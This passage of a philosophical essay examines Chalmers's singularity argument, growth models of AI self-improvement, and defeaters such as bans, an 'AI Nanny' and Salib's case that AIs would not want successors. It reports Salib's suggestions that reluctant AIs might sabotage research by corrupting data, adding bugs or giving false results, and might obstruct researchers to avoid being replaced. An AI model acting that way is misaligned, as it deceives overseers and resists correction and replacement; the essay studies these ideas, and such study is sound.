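4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 3 could fail if no number of steps of size δ added up to the gap between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers avoids this by treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100.

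That leaves line 2. AI0 was able to create AI1. Suppose AI1 is more intelligent than AI0 by δ and therefore a better designer to the same degree. Then AI1 can create a system that exceeds the best AI0 could create by δ. Since AI0's best is at least as intelligent as AI1, this new system, AI2, is more intelligent than AI1 by at least δ. The same reasoning applies to AI2 and AI3. The condition "absent defeaters" covers the assumption that each system uses its ability. The rest of the reasoning depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion.

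Chalmers notes that the thesis need only hold for one class of systems, one size of step, and however many generations it takes to reach AI++ (perhaps a hundred), so the argument can work even if the thesis does not always hold.

The table shows how much depends on it. In every column, intelligence starts at 1 and the first generation gains 10 per cent. The right-hand column uses Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, with gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on. The middle column is an invented case.

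| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 95% of the last | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.54 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.16 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 6.0 | 1.21 |
| Eventual limit | none | 7.0 | 1.21 |

With steady gains, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation. When the gains halve each generation, it levels off about 21 per cent above the start, and nearly all of that rise comes in the first few generations. The middle column is perhaps more worrying for a defender of the argument. Its gains shrink by only one-twentieth per generation, which would be hard to notice early on, yet intelligence levels off at seven times its starting level. To reach 100 times the starting level from a first gain of 10 per cent, each generation would have to keep about 98 per cent of the previous generation's gain.

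Intelligence could also grow without limit but too slowly for an explosion. If successive generations gained 10 per cent, then a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence would have no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take around 60 billion billion generations.

"Soon after" is easier to satisfy. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. If each generation needed only one three-month run, 49 generations would take about twelve years. At a year per generation, they would take 49 years, which still counts as "within decades".

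Whether the argument succeeds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a scale that adds one point for every tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase adds two points, and equal percentage gains add equal numbers of points. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. That is reasonable, but our intuitions are little help in judging whether one superhuman machine is 10 per cent or 5 per cent more intelligent than another.

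Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on what he calls the structure of intelligence space. He added that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on them.

### McDermott and Bringsjord

The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, as in the right-hand column of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, since each AI(n+1) must beat AI(n) by at least δ. He is right, but the definitions guarantee only that the series would reach AI++ if it continued, and they can't guarantee that it continues. If δ is 10 per cent, a second machine that gains only 5 per cent isn't an AI2. McDermott's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt proportionality, which Chalmers accepts is open to question.

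McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. But the amplification premise doesn't require one method to keep working forever. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, and to make leaps across intelligence space as well as gradual improvements. He would also find it extremely surprising if the "meanderings of evolution" had come close to the highest possible intelligence.

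Even if they had, he thinks machines could gain a great deal from speed and numbers. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Doing five years of work in a second is a speed-up of about 160 million times, without counting the number of geniuses. Such a being would transform the world. But by Chalmers's definitions, extra speed doesn't count as extra intelligence, so the being would be a substitute for AI++ and not an example of it.

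The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing ones, and that a process starting from ordinary AI therefore can't reach AI++. A Turing-level system can do only what an ordinary computer with unlimited memory could do, while a super-Turing system can solve problems that no such computer can. Bringsjord added that humans are super-Turing and AI is not, in which case even the equivalence premise is false.

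Bringsjord's argument equates intelligence with computational class, which isn't what people ordinarily mean by it. Mice, apes and Einstein may all be Turing-level, so the class covers a huge range of intelligence. Chalmers points out that Bringsjord gives no reason to place humans near the top of that range. The impossibility result covers only machines that rely on their internal resources and on digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, a machine that can manipulate physical objects might assemble a super-Turing device from them. If human brains already use such processes, engineers could presumably use them too. These replies seem sufficient, and they don't depend on proportionality.

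### Thorstad's case against proportionality

Chalmers's positive case for the thesis is short. Small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing important. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might therefore lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10 per cent.

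Thorstad (2024) addresses the question that the commentators did not, objecting in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Turing is a single data point. Sceptics can accept that returns were high at one moment but deny that they will stay high through a long series of improvements. The example also favours high returns, because the easy discoveries were still available in the early days of computing.

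Thorstad also objects that the argument shifts from intelligence to design capacity. The proportionality thesis is about what more intelligent systems can design, but the example compares people's capacities to design. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers might replace "intelligence" with "design capacity" throughout, but then the machine has to inherit some design capacity, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any. It also isn't obvious that the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small.

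These criticisms of the example seem right, but they show that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false. To argue that it is false, Thorstad cites evidence that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

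Research productivity also fell in semiconductors, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry made up the difference with far more people and money. Thorstad argues that machines can't escape this decline by being better researchers, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

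The chess evidence against proportionality is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains. A steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same history of computer chess can be described as linear or exponential, depending on whether one plots ratings or odds. The linear description therefore can't count against proportionality without an argument for preferring the rating scale, though this doesn't prove that chess programs improve exponentially in any deep sense.

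Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than Chalmers needs. His target is a hypothesis that intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, usually faster than exponentially. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he treats as often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But twenty years is easily "within decades", and the amplification premise needs only steady proportional growth over a limited range. The evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find still threatens the premise, because it calls steady growth into question.

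### A growth model with both forces in it

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought researcher Tom Davidson answer sceptics of the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces weaker objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also think strong growth assumptions are plausible, and support them with data on machine learning and a mathematical model.

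Models of this type start from a law that economists use for the growth of ideas. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives it in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas become harder to find, so the model already includes Thorstad's fishing problem.

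With human researchers, E depends on how many people society trains and pays. Once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same computers run more researchers, so E grows along with A. If E is proportional to A, the law becomes dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), up to a constant. The percentage growth rate then rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. In the fishing analogy, the remaining fish are harder to catch, but every catch adds anglers. Semiconductor research needed eighteen times as much effort because its progress didn't increase the number of researchers in this way.

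Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 16 per cent less time than the one before, and seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, take 4.4 years. If β is 1, diminishing returns are strong enough that each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last, and seven doublings take 12.5 years. Progress in the second case slows from the start, so there is no explosion in the strict sense, but A still increases 128-fold well within Chalmers's time frame. Diminishing returns therefore have to be quite severe to defeat a claim about decades.

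The assumption that E grows in proportion to A is disputed. A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining that a leading laboratory could duplicate Ava, one of its talented researchers. The copies would all start with Ava's ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a laboratory that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to take on less and less able people. He concedes that strict proportionality isn't a conceptual truth. Part of the objection concerns λ, which already allows for duplicated effort. The rest, about a shared way of thinking, seems hard to settle without running such copies.

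Chan and colleagues measure the "returns to research effort" with a number, r, which is above 1 when growth in research labour outruns diminishing returns. They report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both acceleration and decline. (Their draft mistakenly gave the lower end as 0.082.)

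A bigger problem with using these models to defend Chalmers is that in many of them, A measures how efficiently software uses computing power, not how intelligent it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard models for blurring the two, and Ord says that they describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. But if each were only as intelligent as a top human, they would not amount to AI++.

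Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies here, because the quantity that grows in the model isn't the one the thesis is about. Ord answers that efficiency gives a lower bound, since at any point the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more. That is plausible, but it assumes that work on intelligence keeps producing gains, which is the point in dispute.

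Ord also generalizes the worry about single data points. Unless we already know the form of the growth law, we can't tell from returns over a finite period whether a process will explode. This is less of a problem for Chalmers than for people who predict infinite growth, because he needs the thesis to hold for only perhaps a hundred generations. Even so, we can't infer much about the fortieth generation from results in the first few.

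### What the evidence from 2026 can show

A direct test of proportionality would need to measure, for each generation, both how much more intelligent the designer is than its predecessor and how much the systems it can design have improved. One can increase without the other. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system may keep producing better AI agents by a fixed procedure without getting better at producing improvements. Most of the recent evidence covers only one of these measurements.

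Some of the evidence shows how much of the work AI now does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. AI systems are therefore taking over the work of designing AI, as they must at some point if AI1 is to create AI2. But the figure doesn't measure how good the resulting designs are. AI could be doing a quarter of the work because it costs less than human researchers, and the next model might be no better than one made by people alone.

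Evidence about the quality of the work bears more directly on the proportionality thesis. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. Picking good ideas is a large part of design ability, so these results suggest that design ability is growing along with the systems' other abilities. But these are isolated comparisons with people. A test of proportionality would compare each generation of machines with the one before to see whether gains in design ability kept up with gains in intelligence.

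Machines can also succeed on benchmarks without making real work faster, and Thorstad's point about bottlenecks helps to explain why. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, however clever the machines are. Someone who looked only at the pace of progress could therefore miss a real improvement in design ability.

Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are likely approaching it. A defender of Chalmers can fairly reply that this is no evidence against him, because his thesis is about what AI+ systems could design, and systems that still need people for much of the work don't test it. For the same reason, the successes of present systems support the thesis only indirectly. Better evidence may come soon,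 since some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

Even a clear change in the pace of progress would be hard to interpret. If AI began to improve several times faster within a year, the cause might be AI systems doing research, but it might also be extra computing power or a single good idea from a person. A steady pace might mean that AI contributed little, or that it contributed a lot while the problems became harder.

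In principle, researchers could run a better test by giving successive generations of AI the same design task and computing budget, with no human help, and comparing the systems that each generation builds. On the earlier arithmetic, they would have to distinguish a process that keeps 98 per cent of each gain from one that keeps 95 per cent. Meanwhile, companies could publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues ask. Outsiders could then at least compare how fast research effort and its results are growing.

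## How to judge motivational defeaters

If superintelligence never arrives even though people and machines could create it, Chalmers thinks the most likely explanation is that somebody didn't want it to. He barely argues for this, but his remarks on the alternatives suggest a reason. He expects known energy sources to last for many generations of AI+, and he expects the machines to find more after that. Greater intelligence would therefore help to overcome a shortage, but not necessarily reluctance, since a more intelligent machine might be quicker to notice that a successor would threaten it. This ranking doesn't mean that he expects a defeater.

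The term "motivational defeater" covers three different cases. People may not want to build the next system. People or states may stop others from building it. Or AI+ systems may decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they conclude that successors are against their interests.

Human reluctance prevents an intelligence explosion only if everyone who could take the next step shares it. Prevention can succeed even when thousands of researchers are eager to continue, if someone has the power to stop them all. Machine reluctance matters only if the machines, rather than their owners, decide what gets built.

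### How to classify a ban

Suppose a government outlaws training any system more intelligent than a person and confiscates a laboratory's chips. The government is acting on a motive. But the researchers still want to build such a system and can't because they have no hardware, which looks like an unfavourable circumstance. If we apply the principle in footnote 10 to the researchers alone, the ban is a situational defeater.

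Chalmers counts active prevention as a motivational defeater. His wording allows this because he refers to an absent or contrary motivation that keeps a capacity from being used, without requiring that the motivation belong to whoever has the capacity. This seems the better choice, because a laboratory's shortage of chips would end if the government that caused it changed its mind, whereas a shortage caused by an earthquake would not.

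Chalmers's conclusion holds under either classification, because a ban is a defeater in both. The label matters more for a forecast, because a forecaster can easily count the same ban twice. Someone who gives a ban a 10 per cent chance, and includes it under both changed motives and hardware shortages, has added 10 points too many. The label also affects what evidence to look for. How long a ban lasts depends on politics and enforcement, so the world's chip supply is little help in predicting it.

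### Will people lose interest?

Chalmers thinks most people may turn against AI or AI+ as it gets closer. *BOOK DRAFT* doubts that people will lack interest, given how curious humans are and how much power human-level AI would bring.

That answer looks even better in 2026. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) names Recursive, a company that describes its work as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence", and three other start-ups in the same field. The large AI companies are interested too. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon is a critic and was not stating company policy, but his account gives no sign that the companies have lost interest.

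Many people are also reluctant to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which does the same in turn. In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. The conditions ranged from stronger cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to make advanced AI good for humanity, and one member withdrew because he could not imagine any reasonable list. But people who attend such an event are more worried than most, and few of them could stop a company's research. A resignation also has little effect if the company can hire someone else.

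A leading company's hesitation would matter more. According to Conitzer, Anthropic's 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* encourages people to work out how to slow or pause the technology. But if only one company stopped, its competitors could still take the next step. Disinclination therefore seems the least likely of the three cases, unless worried people persuade governments to restrain the other companies.

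### Can states restrain themselves and each other?

Chalmers thinks that legal, financial or military prevention is entirely possible, though he doubts that it could work indefinitely. In a footnote, he reports discussing with cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed them first. The government would see an American AI+ as risky but a Chinese one as far worse. Chalmers adds that one might even expect an arms race.

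The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar argument in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Both arguments are about one country stopping alone, and they apply much less to an agreement between countries to stop together.

A simple game from Conitzer helps to show when such an agreement could hold. Each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts, and expected damage of r to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

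| | Other player starts | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| You hold back | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so a selfish player should start if r is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by starting but both end up worse off than if neither had. When r is below 1/2, both gain from the race. When r is above 1, even a purely selfish player does better by not starting.

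The result changes if a second project adds no danger, perhaps because self-improving AI will either destroy civilisation whoever builds it or never do so. A player whose rival has already started then might as well join in and collect the benefit. If r is above 1, there are two stable outcomes, one where both start and one where neither does. Game theorists call this game a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would leave their candles unlit if the other did, but would light them if the other were going to anyway.

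A treaty needs inspections and penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side would gain by cheating, but in a Stag Hunt neither side gains by cheating if it trusts the other to hold back. The West Point view is reasonable if, as it assumes, the rival will carry on regardless. That assumption might be false if both governments came to believe that r was large. The footnote is also a report of one conversation around 2010, so it's weak evidence of what the American government would do.

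### What American lawmakers have proposed

When Claude 2 was a current model, the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* was already calling for a halt to the development of AI models until safety was properly discussed, but development continued.

By December 2026, members of Congress had gone beyond discussion and made specific proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) describes three, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model.

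These proposals bear on prevention, but most of their provisions would not be defeaters for Chalmers's argument. His argument is about what people and machines build, whether or not companies sell it. A laboratory could build AI+ and use it to design something better without releasing either system to the public. Restrictions on release would reduce the income from such a project, and perhaps the money available for the next one, but they wouldn't directly stop the work.

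The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A strict limit could delay the step from AI to AI+, but it would also need to cover laboratories abroad, or the West Point objection would apply.

Proposals are also slow to become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor of the House. In an opinion piece, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another of the three proposals, and might make it legally harder to stop the release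 of a dangerous model. If that is right, even a company that publicly discusses slowing down may resist binding limits. Chalmers expected competition to push in this direction.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel doubts that governments can keep up with the technology, and suggests giving the job to a machine. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work and helping to abolish disease and scarcity. It would also be strongly inhibited from rapidly changing its own intelligence, and required to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

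The case for building it has five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically halt technological progress.
2. Small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources.
3. People will be less and less able to monitor what others are developing.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to create than a technology that is very likely to bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

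Goertzel's paper for the symposium on Chalmers's article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents an AI Nanny as one plausible way for a motivational defeater to arise. The Nanny combines two of the cases because it prevents others from building more intelligent systems and is itself reluctant to become one. The Nanny would already be AI+, so it would block only the last step, from AI+ to AI++.

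The Nanny's 200-year limit far exceeds the "decades" Chalmers allows for the last step. But if the Nanny kept to that limit, superintelligence could still arrive within centuries, which might not be a long delay by his standards. The symposium paper also considers a version that would prevent a singularity forever, which would be a full defeater.

In his reply, Chalmers objects that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. By the time anyone finishes a Nanny at one level, someone else will probably have built an ordinary system at the next level, making the Nanny obsolete. An enormous worldwide project might avoid this, but he doubts that countries could coordinate well enough. A single rogue project that broke away before the Nanny was complete might leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

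Chalmers and Goertzel make different comparisons. Goertzel's fourth premise is that a Nanny is easier to build than a good singularity. Chalmers says that a Nanny is harder to build than an unrestrained AI of equal intelligence. Both could be right. In that case, the Nanny would arrive too late in a race but still be the easier of the two safe options.

The objection also depends on how far ahead the Nanny's builders are. If they had a three-year lead and the extra work took one year, they could finish in time. Goertzel thinks the Nanny could then spot dangerous projects as easily as an intelligent person could supervise a room full of chimpanzees. That seems reasonable if the people being watched have only human intelligence to work with, but much less so if they already have an AI more intelligent than the Nanny, which is the situation Chalmers describes.

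The fourth premise has a further problem. The LessWrong entry *Nanny AI* reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making any very powerful AI friendly to humans. If so, building the Nanny first saves little work, and Goertzel loses his main reason for doing it. He might answer that a machine that barely changes itself is easier to keep safe than one that rewrites itself repeatedly. This is plausible, but the Nanny would still control a vast number of robots, and a mistake in its goals could be very hard to correct.

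### A defeater installed on purpose

Chalmers makes a more modest suggestion, a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers would give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong negative value for creating further systems. People could then study these machines at leisure and decide whether to continue. If they did, the next generation would start with the same negative value, and so on. His maxims for handling a singularity include "Go slow" and the rule that the first AIs should negatively value creating successors.

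This would be a motivational defeater of the third kind, in which the machines decline because of their design. But people could lift it, and if they approved every generation, the explosion would still happen, just later. For instance, a two-year study after every three-month training run would lengthen the earlier example of 49 generations from about 12 years to about 110.

Chalmers concedes that the method is "very far from foolproof". Another value might override a machine's reluctance, for example if the machine believed that only a powerful successor could avert a catastrophe. The method also restrains only those who adopt it. In 2012, Chalmers wrote that somebody would probably produce an AI+ system with no confinement eventually, and there seems to be no reason to expect better compliance with this method.

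A strong aversion to creating successors also conflicts with what companies want from AI in 2026, because it would make a system a poor assistant in AI research, where companies already use AI for a growing share of the work. A narrower rule might allow the system to help people with research but not to start its own projects. That would preserve more of the system's commercial value, but the rule would slow AI progress less as the system did more of the work.

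### Salib's argument that AI would not want to improve itself

Machines might also decline to create successors even if nobody designed them to refuse. Chalmers briefly mentions that AI+ systems may be intelligent enough to realise that successors are not in their interests. The law professor Peter Salib develops this idea fully in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that improved AIs threaten the AIs that create them, for the same reasons that AI threatens humans.

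The usual view is that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this argument on a page called *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* Salib replies that a smarter successor helps with an AI's goal only if it has the same goal. Ensuring that it does is the problem of alignment, which he thinks AIs would find about as hard as people do.

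In his example, people reward a system, AI1, for making paper clips. During its training, bending metal reliably brings the reward, and AI1 comes to care about bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable system, AI2, with the same reward. AI2 discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to care about casting. AI2 is an improvement by the original measure, but to AI1 it is a powerful rival that wants to use all the metal for casting instead of bending.

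AI1 can't easily avoid this by copying its real goal into AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody knows how to read. Even a perfect copy could be a competitor. If AI1's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, a copy whose goal is to do the same will need the same metal.

Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests. Each chest needed a key, and chests always outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake. The experiment supports the claim that trained goals can differ from intended ones, but it supports the rest of the argument only by analogy, because the AI wasn't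 creating a successor.

Salib argues that whether a real AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align an improved system with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
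| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it has solved alignment |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without stopping |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the order in the first row is by far the most likely, because easier abilities usually appear before harder ones. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. If he is right, this defeater would block progress at the step to AI+ or soon after it, but only until the AIs solved alignment, which might take them a few months or many decades.

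### The best reply to Salib

One reply is that some improvements are much safer than others. An AI could run on faster hardware or use better tools without retraining itself. Salib accepts that a hardware upgrade carries relatively little risk, though he thinks even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. This reply helps Chalmers little, because his argument is not about gains in speed.

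Another reply is that it may be worth building a successor even at the risk that it won't share the AI's goal. Suppose an AI has a probability q of staying in operation, and can achieve 1 unit of its goal if it does. A successor has a probability p of sharing the goal, and could achieve V units if it does and none if it doesn't. An AI that cares only about the expected result will then build the successor if pV is greater than q. If p is only 0.2, it will do so whenever V is above 5, even if it is certain to stay in operation. With the same p and a V of only 3, it will still do so if q is below 0.6.

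Salib points out that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, which is a reason to think q may be low. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but for an AI that can't obstruct it, it is a reason to hurry. An uncertain ally may be better than a successor that people designed without regard for the AI's goals.

The best reply is that the people who own the machines may want the next system even if the machines don't. Salib concedes that people might push AI to superhuman levels themselves. They might also improve AI using narrow AI tools with no awareness of their own goals, which he calls a serious danger. A machine's reluctance matters only if it can refuse the work or sabotage it unnoticed. Salib suggests that it might corrupt data, add bugs or mislead researchers with false results. So his defeater requires AIs that have goals of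 their own and that people have failed to control.

Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so after a single request with no real instructions. When Conitzer asked for improvements, it readily tried many, with some success. The experiment shows that an AI can help build other AIs without apparent reluctance. It can't show how an AI+ would treat a superior AI, because the new model was far weaker than its creator and posed no threat. According to Salib, GPT-4 could already explain why an improved AI might endanger the original. But Salib's prediction of a plateau requires AIs to act on that risk, and being able to explain it is evidently not enough to make them do so.

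### Is one willing machine enough?

Even if Salib were right about most AIs, a few might be different. Chalmers considers the reply that a singularity needs only one AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+. He grants that this may well be correct if such a system comes first, but says that other AI+ systems may be able to control a later one and block the path to AI++.

The reply is less secure than it seems, even when the willing system comes first. That system will be only slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and it will need hardware that people may be able to take away. Its successors must also be willing. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on this willingness, the chance of passing it on 49 times in a row is about 61 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance each time, this falls to about 8 per cent. These figures are for a single line of descent,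 but the chance would be much better if each system created several successors.

If the willing system comes later, whether the others try to stop it depends largely on why they haven't built successors themselves. An AI+ that would rather prove theorems has no particular reason to interfere, but one that fears being destroyed by a superior has an excellent reason, because a superintelligence is dangerous to it whoever builds it. The reply therefore works well against simple lack of interest, and much less well against the kind of fear that Salib describes.

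Frightened AIs would still have to cooperate. Salib thinks they might do this better than people, because they could show one another their code and predict the behaviour of exact copies of themselves, and because there would be very few of them at first. But he accepts that their number would grow if people kept making new ones, and that cooperation could then break down. The guards also have to succeed every time. If they had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts were independent, their chance of stopping a hundred in a row would be about 37 per cent.

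The companies of 2026 make it more likely that a willing system will come first. A company that aims at self-improving superintelligence will presumably train its systems to be good at building better ones and replace any that refuse. If such a company is the first to reach AI+, its system will probably be willing to continue, or at least obedient enough to do so when asked. To prevent that, other people would have to intervene before the first AI+ existed, since there would be no other AI+ systems to restrain it.

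## How to judge situational defeaters

Even willing builders need a functioning civilisation and enough materials. Chalmers recognises two situational defeaters, disasters and resource limitations, and gives them a single paragraph. Most of the later evidence is about resources, especially computing power ("compute").

### Disasters

Chalmers can't rule out a global war or a nanotechnological accident that stops technological progress entirely before AI or AI+ arrives. Artificial systems might also cause such a disaster. He doubts that facts about AI alone could rule these disasters out.

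Only a severe disaster would be a defeater over centuries. If a nuclear war set research back fifty years, AI could still arrive "before long". The same war would matter more if it happened after AI+ but before AI++, because it could use up the decades that Chalmers allows for the last step.

Chalmers's generous time frames give disasters longer to happen. If the risk of a disaster bad enough to end technological progress is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent over 30 years and 95 per cent over 300. This doesn't affect his conditional conclusion, but anyone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away should greatly lower their estimate of the chance that it will arrive at all.

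The yearly risk may also rise as AI improves. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seems about to gain a decisive military lead, its rivals might take pre-emptive action. They add that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer every dose of a vaccine.

A disaster that AI systems cause is not always a defeater. Chan and colleagues think losing control of such systems could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. But Chalmers's definition of a defeater covers the capacities of artificial systems as well as those of humans. Human extinction would probably end the process unless the machines could run power stations and chip factories without people, in which case they could go on to build AI++.

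### Prinz's simulators

Prinz's prediction of a catastrophe rests partly on Bostrom's simulation argument. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, the argument tries to show that at least one of three claims is true, not that we live in a simulation. Roughly, the claims are that almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate people in detail, that almost no civilisations that can do this choose to, and that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

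Chalmers reports Prinz's argument that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings would create many more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat.

Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but disputes Prinz's use of it. He thinks nobody will be watching the great majority of simulations. Superintelligent scientists might leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and collect the statistics at the end. The main danger to the scientists is "leakage", in which simulated beings affect the outside world, and it is greatest when someone is observing the simulation. With safeguards against leakage, an unobserved simulation might pose little threat, so its creators would have no need to destroy it.

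This weakens the motive that Prinz attributes to the simulators, but they might have others. They could end a run because it had produced enough data, or because a world full of superintelligent machines took too many resources to simulate. They could also install an automatic cut-off that needed no observer. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* considers other possible triggers, namely our own simulation technology and experiments that test whether we live in a simulation. We know nothing about what simulators would want, so it is very hard to put a probability on any of this.

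Prinz's argument also assumes that some civilisation has already reached superintelligence, so it is a poor objection to the claim that intelligent beings have the capacity to reach it. Chalmers can treat the simulators' intervention as one more defeater.

### Energy, money and physical limits

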